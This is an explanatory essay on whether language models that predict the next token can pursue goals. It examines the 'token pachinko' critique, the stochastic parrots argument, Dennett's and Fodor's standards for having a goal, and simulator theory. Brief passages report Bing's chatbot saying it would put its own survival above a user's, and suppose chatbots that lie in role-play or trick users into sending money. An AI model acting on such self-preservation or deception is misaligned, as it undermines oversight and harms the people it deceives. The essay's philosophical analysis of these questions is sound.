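# Can next-token prediction produce goal-directed reasoning? The "token pachinko" critique of language models and the replies to it

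## How a language model writes text, and what it means to pursue a goal

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A short routine then picks one piece, adds it to the text and runs the program again. Developers build such a model by training a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights, on enormous quantities of text. The first and longest stage of training adjusts the weights so that the network gives high probability to the piece that actually came next. Developers use models of this kind in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and now also in agents that browse the web, write software and carry out tasks over many steps.

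People disagree about whether a language model can pursue goals. The pachinko view, named after the Japanese game in which steel balls bounce down through a field of pins, holds that a model only samples from a distribution and that no agent is producing the text. Others answer that predicting text well requires reasoning about goals, or that later training gives the model goals. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) point out that if everyone became convinced that these systems merely predict the next token, it would be hard to see why anyone should think they might pose an existential threat.

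### Tokens and the training loss

Models read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The splits need not follow meaning. The older GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which is a large part of why such models can struggle with long sums.

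At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these along the text gives the probability of the whole, by what mathematicians call the chain rule:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The rule is an identity that holds for any distribution over texts, including texts by an author who chose the last line before writing the first. So the fact that a model works token by token does not by itself show whether it has foresight.

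Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is −log p, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.1 the loss is 2.30, and at 1 it is zero. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the losses along a text add up to −log of the probability of the whole text. For example, a token given a probability of 0.5 followed by one given 0.1 produces a total loss of 3.00, which is −log 0.05. An algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the loss and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, over billions of steps.

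Training with this loss pushes the network to give each possible continuation a probability that matches how often it occurs in the training text, rather than to put all the probability on the most common one. Suppose "mat" follows the words "The cat is on the" in two thirds of the places where they occur in that text. The average loss is then lowest if the model gives "mat" a probability of two thirds and divides the remaining third among the other continuations according to how often each occurs.

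During training, the network is always given the real preceding text, no matter how badly it would have continued that text itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the finished model writes, it has only its own earlier output to build on. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) that discussions of "next-token prediction" need to distinguish these two situations.

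### Drawing a sentence

Suppose the prompt is "The cat is on the" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token and only three continuations are at all likely. The last layer of the network gives each a raw score, say 2 for "mat", 1 for "roof" and 0 for "table". The program turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. It can first divide all the scores by a number called the temperature, which makes the probabilities more or less even.

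| Temperature | mat | roof | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The program then samples a token, which means it draws one at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, it draws "roof" about one time in four. If it does, the text becomes "The cat is on the roof". The network takes this whole text as input and computes new probabilities for the next token. Suppose the program next draws "and", which has a probability of 0.3, and then "won't", which has a probability of 0.2. It goes on to draw "come", then "down", and eventually a special token that ends the text. The first three draws together had a probability of 0.24 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.014, so another run from the same prompt would very likely produce a different sentence.

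The loop has no step for going back to change a word. Once "roof" is in the text, the model computes every later distribution from text that includes it, even though "mat" was more likely. The network may or may not have already computed something about a stranded cat when it scored "roof"; the loop works the same way in either case.

### The objective, the computation and the draw

"It just predicts the next token" can refer to a language model's training objective, the computation inside the trained network, or the procedure that draws tokens from the output. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about language models.

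The objective is the loss described above. It shapes the network's weights only during training, and the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The loss also depends only on the network's outputs. A network that had memorised a million sums and one that had learned to add could both give a high probability to the right token after "17 + 25 =", and their loss would be similarly low on the sums that both get right.

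The computation is what happens between the prompt and the probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with many layers in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. What those layers have learned to compute is an empirical question. The philosopher Ned Block showed why it matters in 1981, when he imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that holds a pre-written answer to every possible remark. Its conversation would match a person's, but most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, because it only looks things up. Millière and Buckner propose treating "this model is a Blockhead" as the hypothesis to refute. They think the evidence refutes it, though they grant that models can also reproduce long stretches of training text.

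They also name the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some mental capacity because a more modest description of it is also true. A piano is a set of hammers striking strings, but it still produces harmony. This shows that being a next-token predictor does not rule out reasoning, but it is not evidence that any reasoning takes place.

The random draw that selects each token is not part of the network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a language model as a function that outputs probability distributions, with sampling as "bells and whistles" around it. Always taking the most probable token, a setting called temperature zero, removes the randomness. The model then, in principle, writes the same text each time it gets the same prompt, and its layers still do the same kind of computation as before. This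 is a problem for arguments against agency that rely on randomness, but not for those that rely on how the network computes.

### From base model to agent

Most of the language models under debate have been through several kinds of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes in order. The first is pre-training, which uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned only next-token prediction. A base model writes fluently but, as Millière and Buckner note, has no intrinsic preference for truthful or useful language. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as on an exam sheet.

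Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, typically with the same loss as before. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs instead of copying given text, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a second model that has learned to predict how people rank responses, or from a check that a computer can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

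Grzankowski and his co-authors think this later training determines what the system is. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers redesigned it for children. WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, however many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reformulated the basic product for lubrication. They argue that language models are like Play-Doh because developers go on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. On this argument, a pure base model would still be like WD-40. The argument is about function, meaning what developers shaped the model to do, so it doesn't show what computation happens inside the model. They also argue that a model must learn the structure of sentences and paragraphs to predict well, and this second argument does apply to base models.

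Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A system without such steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning system first listed pencils, coffee beans and candles, compared them with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. It used the same loop as before, but the written steps became input, so the network could build on an intermediate result that it could not have reached in a single pass.

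The last layer is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. When the model writes a request for a web search, the scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting AI agents as designed to pursue goals, which users often specify in ordinary language. Engineers use "goal" freely in this way, but someone could accept that the whole system pursues a goal and still deny that the model inside it does.

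### Two standards for having a goal

A system is goal-directed, as the term is used here, if it chooses actions because they lead to an outcome and changes them when others would lead there better. A thermostat barely qualifies. It closes a switch when the room is too cold, and if the boiler has broken down, it only keeps the switch closed. A chess program fits the definition better because it compares lines of play and finds another attack when the opponent blocks one, though it can only move pieces on a board. A person in a cold room has a wider range of options, such as lighting a fire, phoning a plumber, putting on a coat or going to sit with the neighbours.

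The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, uses this variety to test whether a system has a goal. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single physical mechanism covers all and only those behaviours, but they share the fact that the animal wants food. One mechanism explains every case of a thermostat's behaviour, so saying that the thermostat wants something adds nothing to the explanation.

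Bennett was replying to Daniel Dennett, who set a less demanding standard. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first works from its physical make-up, and the second from what it was designed to do. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. If this third method reliably yields many correct predictions about a system, that is enough, on Dennett's account, for the system to really have beliefs and desires.

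An obvious objection is that this account would attribute goals to everything. Dennett admits that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent whose only desire is to stay where it is. He excludes it because we learn nothing new about the lectern by taking the stance, whereas taking it toward a chess computer lets us narrow dozens of legal moves to the few worth making. Another objection is that goals would then exist only for observers who know too little to predict behavior from physics. Dennett replies that Martians who could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

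In *True Believers*, Dennett says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it then works is "perfectly objective". Later writers sometimes overlook the second point. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads the stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth exists about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, a reading Dennett rejects, at least in *True Believers*.

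Turning the stance into a measurement is harder than stating it. Rajcic and Søgaard examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a system's behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that assuming the system optimises some outcome predicts that behaviour well. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. But the mouse would take the same path whether it wanted this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems too strong, because an experimenter can replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse behaves differently. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result that an observer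 can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour if the observer can design the environments, sees everything, and can assume that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Tests of language models rarely come near these conditions.

The stricter standard concerns a system's inner states. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* calls intentional realists, hold that explaining behaviour requires inner states that have content and that have their effects because of that content. A shopping list wedged under a door fails the second condition, because it holds the door open by its thickness and the words on it play no part. For a model to have a goal in this sense, something in its computation must represent the outcome and must steer the output because it represents that outcome. Dennett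 thought it likely that some version of this account is true of human brains, but he insisted that it is a second empirical claim, which could be false even if the pattern in behaviour is real.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, tried to test for such states directly. They looked for an inner state that forms before the action begins, can be carried out by different sequences of steps, and lasts while the action runs. Their main model was the post-trained Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and its prompts listed two to four small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads whose output just before a task encoded which operation came next. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually went on to write the same operation in C++, with different tokens. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial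 implementations. They also report that models of this size do not robustly keep to a goal when they meet an obstacle.

Two readers could accept every number in that experiment and still disagree about whether the model pursues a goal. One sees an inner state that represents an operation and causes it, and calls that a goal, if a small one. The other asks what the model does when its first route fails, and finds too little there to call a pursuit. The reverse can happen with an agent that rebooks a cancelled flight without help, when nobody has found any representation of the trip inside it. On Dennett's standard, the behavior may be enough to settle that the agent has a goal, while on Fodor's the question is still almost entirely open.

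## The "token pachinko" critique: sampling without an agent

People who hold the pachinko view think they can settle the question from how a language model produces text, without testing its behaviour or searching its layers for goals. In pachinko, a player fires ball bearings into an upright cabinet full of pins. Each ball drops from pin to pin until it lands in a winning pocket or falls out at the bottom, and the layout of the pins fixes the odds of each outcome. If balls land in winning pockets unusually often, the credit goes to whoever set the pins, and nobody would say that a ball had been trying to get there. People who hold this view see a language model as a very large pachinko board, where training on human writing has set the pins and the program drops one ball per token. They therefore credit a good answer to the layout of the pins.

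People who hold this version of the critique can agree that models write working software and do well in exams, since a pachinko machine with a good enough layout of pins would do both. They deny only that anything in the process is trying to bring about a result, so higher test scores don't answer their objection.

"Token pachinko" is an informal label with no traceable first use. The image appears in an April 2026 comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where a user called solid_fuel wrote that language models "have momentum, not intent" and were "like an avalanche or a pachinko machine, not an animal". Another user, Kim_Bruning, replied that once a model has written something that looks like a plan, the most likely next tokens are those that follow the plan, which gives the practical equivalent of intent. solid_fuel answered that the model writes the plan with the same loop it uses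 for everything else, and that the result is "determined entirely by the prompt and the random initial seed". The seed is the number that fixes the random draws.

That answer leaves out the weights. Two models given the same prompt and seed will usually write different texts because training gave them different weights. In the pachinko image, the weights are the pins, while the prompt and seed set where the ball starts and which way it bounces. A fully determined system can also have a goal. A chess program's move can follow entirely from the position and the code, even though the program searches for a way to win.

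### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Every token that a language model writes is a draw from a probability distribution.
2. That distribution summarises text that people wrote.
3. No step between the prompt and the token compares possible outcomes with something the system wants.
4. A system without such a step is not an agent.

If all four are true, a language model is not an agent.

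The software chooses every token by a draw. This is true even at temperature zero, if taking the top token counts as a draw with only one possible result.

The claim that the distribution summarises human text is partly true, since training pushes a base model's probabilities towards the frequencies in that text. But most prompts longer than a few sentences have never occurred before, so there are no frequencies to summarise and the network has to extrapolate. It could do so by a crude rule or by working out what the writer wanted, and the claim doesn't specify which. The claim is also incomplete for models trained with reinforcement learning, which shifts probability towards outputs that score highly, whether or not anyone ever wrote that way.

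The sampling routine contains no step that compares outcomes with a desire, but whether the network's layers make such a comparison is disputed. Some critics add that when an agent built on a model does pursue something, the goal lies in the scaffolding.

The last premise is philosophical. Dennett would reject it, because he holds that a reliable enough pattern in behaviour is sufficient for having desires. Fodor would accept something like it.

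The facts about sampling and training data do not establish the disputed claim about desire. A chess program could search ahead, score each legal move by how often it leads to a win, and then pick a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. Each move would be a draw from a distribution, yet the program would compare outcomes before every draw. Critics therefore need a further reason to think that a language model's network does nothing similar, and several scholars have offered one.

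### Words without meaning

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues made the best-known critique related to the pachinko image. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in its training text, without any reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply the meaning, because people are so used to treating language as communication that they find a coherent intention behind a text whether or not there is one. They were writing about models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had only been pretrained. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender calls "stochastic parrots" one of several attempts at a vivid description.

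*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that the paper made a reasonable case about the models of its day but objects that nobody defined the claim clearly. This matters because a vague denial of meaning can turn into a prediction about performance. A commenter on the same post recalls an earlier paper's claim that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Models now complete such sentences easily. The pachinko view is safer here because it includes no prediction about what a model will fail to do.

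A system can pursue a goal without attaching meaning to its symbols. A chess program's symbols refer to nothing outside the game, but the program still plays to win. So accepting everything in the parrot paper doesn't settle whether a language model pursues goals.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that fold proteins, play chess or generate text are separate systems with different purposes, and grouping them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. That is a good reason to examine one kind of system at a time, but it isn't evidence about what a language model's layers compute.

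Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, gives the critics a more useful argument. He was answering a *Nature* commentary that claimed language models already have general intelligence because they perform well across many domains. He objects that engineers optimise these models to produce text that looks thoughtful, so treating such text as evidence of thought is circular. He thinks the power lies in language itself, which the model only rearranges.

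This is a problem for anyone who applies Dennett's standard to a chatbot, because a system trained to match what agents write will look like an agent in writing, whatever is going on inside. The objection is weaker when we can check something besides the writing. Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that codes. The same seems to apply to an agent that rebooks a cancelled flight, since the traveller either has a seat or doesn't. An experimenter can also cancel the second flight and see what the agent does next.

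### The likeliest answer and the best one

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting text gives a system no goal, and that without a goal there is no right thing for it to say.

In next-token prediction, the token that came next is the right answer, but only as a prediction. If a base model is given the record of a game between two beginners, the continuation with the lowest loss may be a move that loses the queen for nothing. A chess player would judge that move bad, but the training loss includes no standard for judging moves as good or bad chess. Sutton's point is about training by prediction, so it doesn't directly apply to models that have since gone through reinforcement learning, where a score separates better outputs from worse ones.

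In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein tries to show by calculation that an agent and a next-word predictor can't always make the same choice. An agent picks the action that best serves its desires, given its beliefs, while a next-word predictor picks the description of an action that is most likely to follow the prompt.

One of his cases is a betting game. Suppose two events, A and B, cannot both happen, and a model is uncertain how likely each one is. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the view that A has a 30% chance and B a 40% chance, 0.3 to 10% and 20%, and 0.3 to 20% and 10%. If the model always gives the answer with the most weight, it answers 30% for A and 40% for B. But it also answers 30% for "A or B", because two of the three views give that total and their combined weight is 0.6.

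The model will therefore pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, and it will sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 in every case, because it pays $70, receives $30, and owes the buyer of the "A or B" ticket any $100 it wins on the other two. A person with the same uncertainty could average the three views by weight. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly.

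Goldstein's other main case concerns preferences. Suppose the options are trips to Athens, Berlin and Cairo, and the model's answers reflect these probabilities for how the speaker ranks them:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Athens, Berlin, Cairo | 0.4 |
| Berlin, Cairo, Athens | 0.2 |
| Cairo, Athens, Berlin | 0.2 |
| Cairo, Berlin, Athens | 0.2 |

Athens ranks above Berlin with a total probability of 0.6, so a model that takes the likelier answer chooses Athens over Berlin. By the same margin, it chooses Berlin over Cairo and Cairo over Athens. Such a model would pay a little each time to exchange Cairo for Berlin, Berlin for Athens, and Athens for Cairo, ending up where it started with less money. Random sampling makes matters worse, because a model can then answer in a cycle even if it gives probability to only two different rankings.

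However, each ranking in the table is consistent by itself. The cycle arises only when the rankings are pooled, as in Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox. Five voters, two with the top ranking and one with each of the others, would produce the same cycle by majority vote. So Goldstein's model answers like a crowd of writers and hasn't identified which of them is speaking. If the prompt made the speaker and their preferences clear, a good predictor would have no reason to give cyclic answers.

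Goldstein accepts something close to this. In his cases, each question starts a new conversation. If the questions come in the same conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and it can stay consistent with them. He grants that nothing in principle then prevents the model from being coherent, and suggests that we might speak of an agent of the context, which lasts only as long as the conversation.

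Goldstein's argument also assumes that the probabilities fit together across related questions and stay spread over several answers. The second assumption seems more vulnerable. A model that put nearly all its probability on Athens over Berlin, Berlin over Cairo and Athens over Cairo would have consistent preferences, even though it still wrote by sampling tokens. Goldstein replies that people's statements about likelihoods and preferences vary, so accurate predictions of them will vary too, and that a term in training penalises extreme predictions. This is plausible for a base model asked the question without context. But Goldstein treats post-training as irrelevant to his argument, and it is relevant if it makes a model settle on one answer. How consistent actual models' preferences are is an empirical question.

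People also have cyclic preferences, and Goldstein doesn't think a few of them would rule out desires. He attributes these failures in people to bias or noise that disturbs an underlying tendency to pursue what they want. For a language model, he thinks the better explanation is simply that it follows its token probabilities. This explanation comes close to the Redescription Fallacy, because the dispute is over what produced those probabilities.

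### Randomness and authorship

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the random draw doesn't give a model agency. Writing "roof" when it could have written "mat" looks a little like choosing, but randomness only makes the output harder to predict and doesn't make it the model's own. That seems right, since an atom's decay is also unpredictable and the atom doesn't choose when it happens.

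Keshet's full argument is about moral responsibility. To be responsible, a system must be able to commit itself to what it does, which requires having states that mean something to the system itself and being able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means nothing to the thermometer, because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position, because they learn how tokens relate to other tokens and nothing in them endorses or disowns an output. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

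Most of this could be true of a system that pursues goals. A fox that digs a new hole under the henhouse fence when its old one is blocked is trying to get the hens, but nobody holds it morally responsible. Blame requires much more than goal-directed behaviour.

The paper's claim most relevant to goals is that a model never deliberates or evaluates alternatives. Keshet extends this to reasoning models, arguing that a system that writes several solutions and keeps the most frequent one has counted them without weighing them as reasons. That is a fair description of this method, but his evidence about models in general is mainly the training objective and the sampling step, and neither determines what the model's layers compute. He also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of next-token prediction with teacher forcing but false of reinforcement learning, which trains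 a model on outputs it has sampled.

Keshet considers the reply that an action can have causes and still be free if the agent responds to reasons. He answers that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour. Yet a system could use what it learned from correlations to respond to reasons. One could test for this by changing a relevant fact in the prompt, then an irrelevant one, and comparing how the answer changes. A model that passed wouldn't thereby be an author in Keshet's sense, but the result would count against the claim that reasons make no difference to what it writes.

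### What a board of pins can do

The pachinko comparison also raises the mathematical question of whether a board of pins could reproduce a language model's probabilities. *Pachinko* (Akitaya, Demaine and colleagues, 2016) studies an idealised game in which the balls fall without bouncing. A ball that hits a pin dead centre is equally likely to roll left or right, but one that hits off centre always rolls off on that side, so closely spaced pins can steer it.

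If every ball hits the pins dead centre, each pin sends half the balls one column to the left and half one column to the right, so the average landing place stays directly under the starting point. This rules out many distributions, such as one with a quarter of the balls in one column and three quarters two columns away. A full triangular grid of pins produces a bell curve, with odds of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after two rows.

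Akitaya and colleagues proved that steering removes the limit, so pins can produce any distribution whose probabilities are fractions with a power of two as the denominator, such as 3/8. The number of pins needed grows at most in proportion to nk², where n is the number of outcomes and k is the number of binary digits in each probability. Fractions of this kind can be arbitrarily close to any probability, so a board can approximate any distribution over a finite list of tokens. For the earlier example, "The cat is on the", a board with probabilities of 170/256 for "mat", 63/256 for "roof" and 23/256 for "table" would match the model's probabilities at temperature 1 to within 0.002.

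So the pachinko comparison is more apt than it may look, because a pachinko machine could supply the next word of that sentence about as well as the model does.

It could do so only for that one prompt, though. The pins are fixed, and a ball's earlier path has very little effect on where it goes next. When all hits are dead centre, two balls that reach the same pin by different routes have the same odds from there on. A language model instead recomputes its probabilities for each token from the whole text so far. "The cat is on the roof and" and "The snow is on the roof and" end in the same five words, but a good model will give "melting" very different odds after each.

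By the chain rule, a fixed board could approximate the model's distribution over entire texts if it had a separate region of pins for every text that might have come before. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and each would need its own region. Such a board would be a version of Blockhead. An actual model fits on real hardware because it computes each layout when needed instead of storing one for every text.

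This removes the critique's claim that all the skill lies in a pin layout finished before the ball drops. The network has to work out where the pins should go before each token. The pachinko image doesn't show how it does that, or whether it takes into account where the text is heading.

A critic can correctly reply that the weights stay fixed while the model writes, so the rule for recalculating each token's odds is fixed too. Recalculating odds also isn't enough for having a goal. A weather program calculates a new chance of rain from each day's readings, but it has no goal of making it rain. The chess program that draws its moves at random also recalculates its odds by a fixed rule, but its rule includes a search for ways to win. Finding out which of the two a language model resembles more requires examining what the network computes before each token is drawn.

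## The view that the model imitates agents without being one

Much of what language models write is organised around somebody's goal. A smuggler in a story works out which border guard to bribe, and a chatbot that has made a mistake apologises and asks for another chance. Supporters of the pachinko view can trace this to the training text, but they still have to explain how drawing one token at a time keeps the smuggler pursuing the same goal for several pages. A rival view accepts that goals shape such text, but holds that they belong to the characters and that the model has none.

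The best-known statement of this view is *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. janus compares a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics. Those laws govern the movements of a fox that wants hens, but they don't have that goal themselves. Similarly, the network is a rule for extending a text, and characters develop in the text as the rule is applied repeatedly. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

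There are two reasons to deny that the rule has goals too. First, a base model will continue the story for the smuggler or for the customs officer. It will also write the smuggler's downfall if the story is heading that way, which would be odd if the model shared his aims. Second, under teacher forcing, a model's predictions never become part of the text it sees next, so training can't reward a prediction for its effects on later text. If a model wanted to predict well, we might expect it to steer conversations towards easy text or to resist being switched off, but next-token training gives it no incentive to do either. This second reason concerns what the loss rewards. janus adds the condition that the trained network actually does what is rewarded, which someone would have to check.

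### A reviewer with a private intention

Suppose a film reviewer intends either to praise a film or to pan it, with equal probability. Her review consists only of the words "good" and "bad". Each word is "good" with probability 0.9 if she means to praise the film and 0.1 if she means to pan it. A model is trained on the text of many such reviews, with no record of her intentions.

The best prediction after one "good" comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of praise followed by "good" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and that of panning followed by "good" is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the chance that she intends praise is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. The chance that the next word is "good" is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

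| Review so far | Chance that she intends praise | Chance that the next word is "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| good good | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| good bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can work out the probability of "good good good" in two ways. Choosing the intention first gives ½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365. Drawing each word based on the earlier ones gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.890, which is the same. A program that wrote "good" half the time regardless of the earlier words would produce this review with probability 0.125. So a program that draws one word at a time, and never chooses an intention, can write reviews as consistent as those of a reviewer who made up her mind beforehand.

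A program that draws one token at a time can therefore produce text organised by a goal. But the example doesn't show that the program has the goal. Nobody would say that it likes the film, because all it needs to get every probability right is the number of times "good" has appeared minus the number of times "bad" has. The odds of praise are 9 to the power of that difference.

The reviewer and the program do differ if we can have each choose the second word many times from the same state. A reviewer who intends praise and has written one "good" writes "good" again 90% of the time. The program writes it only 82% of the time, because some of its continuations are those of a reviewer who meant to pan the film.

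### Playing a part without choosing it

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a test of this kind using the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, whereas a person who had thought of an object would name the same one every time.

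They use ChatGPT, a post-trained model, as their example, although their argument is mainly about base models, and they don't report how often the object changes. They also point out that the effect is easy to remove by having the chatbot record its object in a hidden note. A chain of thought can serve as such a note if the software keeps it in the model's input.

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions where the answerer hasn't chosen one in advance. The opening prompt fits many characters, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally.

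Asking what a chatbot's character would say helps us predict when the chatbot will say false things, without having to decide whether the model believes or intends anything. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. It will probably repeat this each time we regenerate the reply, because it is playing a well-informed person from before the final. If it is making up an answer, the answers will vary. A model prompted to play a crooked car dealer should lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who poses as both buyers can therefore catch the lie.

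Proponents of this view explain a model's talk of survival as imitation. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on a version of GPT-4, reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. People in novels and interviews often say such things when threatened, so a model that continues the pattern will write them whether or not it has any interest in surviving.

### What the network works out about an author

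The reviewer example doesn't explain how a real network would keep a text consistent. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the likely author of the text so far, and that these inferences affect what the models write next.

He first tested this on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes a different set, and the third believes both, contradictions included. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no author labels. Of the articles it generated, 31% fitted the first type, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average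 state for articles by the first type, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

Andreas also discusses a less artificial case, a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the sentiment of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews, sometimes with grammatical mistakes. Both networks used an older design than the transformer and had learned only by predicting text.

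The pachinko critique's claim that the model only summarises human text leaves out this kind of structure. The unit carries information about an author's attitude, and changing it changes what the network writes, so it partly meets Fodor's standard for inner states. But it represents the attitude of whoever is writing the current review, and may represent the opposite one in the next review.

Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is not an agent, since it doesn't even keep the same beliefs from one sample to the next. But he allows that in some contexts a language model has beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's motion planner does. If a state inside the network steers a text just as an intention would, it may differ from an intention only in that it doesn't last.

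Such inferences can work well or badly, as examples from a post-trained version of GPT-3 show. Given a story about a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum, the model had Pat the physicist predict that they would land together. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had her expect the ball to land first, then explained her mistake. But the same model also wrote something that no author with coherent beliefs would have meant, about a person who had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, even though she had always made it for them in childhood.

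### Objections to calling the model a simulator

A network may have to compute things that no author computed. Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. Whoever made the list probably multiplied the primes, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict them. Yudkowsky makes this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, and it rules out the idea that a model predicts text simply by re-running the author's thoughts.

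janus's defenders reply that the simulation is of the text. Each new token is one step, and the network is the rule for taking that step, however it works inside. This is a fair reading of the essay, but it weakens the case against the model having goals. A crime novelist often starts with the murderer and works back to the clues, while the detective in the book works forward. The novelist's reasoning doesn't belong to any character, and it serves an aim of the novelist's own, such as keeping readers guessing. If a network also does work that belongs to none of its characters, studying the characters can't show that this work serves no goal.

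Critics also complain that almost any step-by-step system could be called a simulator. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, trained by playing against itself, turns one position into the next by a learned rule, yet it plays to win. Defenders reply that AlphaZero can't be set up to imitate another player. Given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, it searches for the strongest continuation, whereas a good text predictor would predict the moves Carlsen was likely to play.

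I think this answer works, but it changes the view. The view is now that the model's knowledge, skill and aims vary with the prompt while the weights stay the same, and the word "simulator" adds little to that. A goal that appeared whichever character the model was playing would be evidence against this revised view.

A further difficulty is that a character can act in the world. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, a user it tricks into sending money loses that money even if the chatbot was only playing a thief. They say the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does then starts to look moot. It is moot for the victim, but it still matters to someone trying to prevent the next theft, because changing the prompt can remove a goal that came from the prompt but not one built into the weights.

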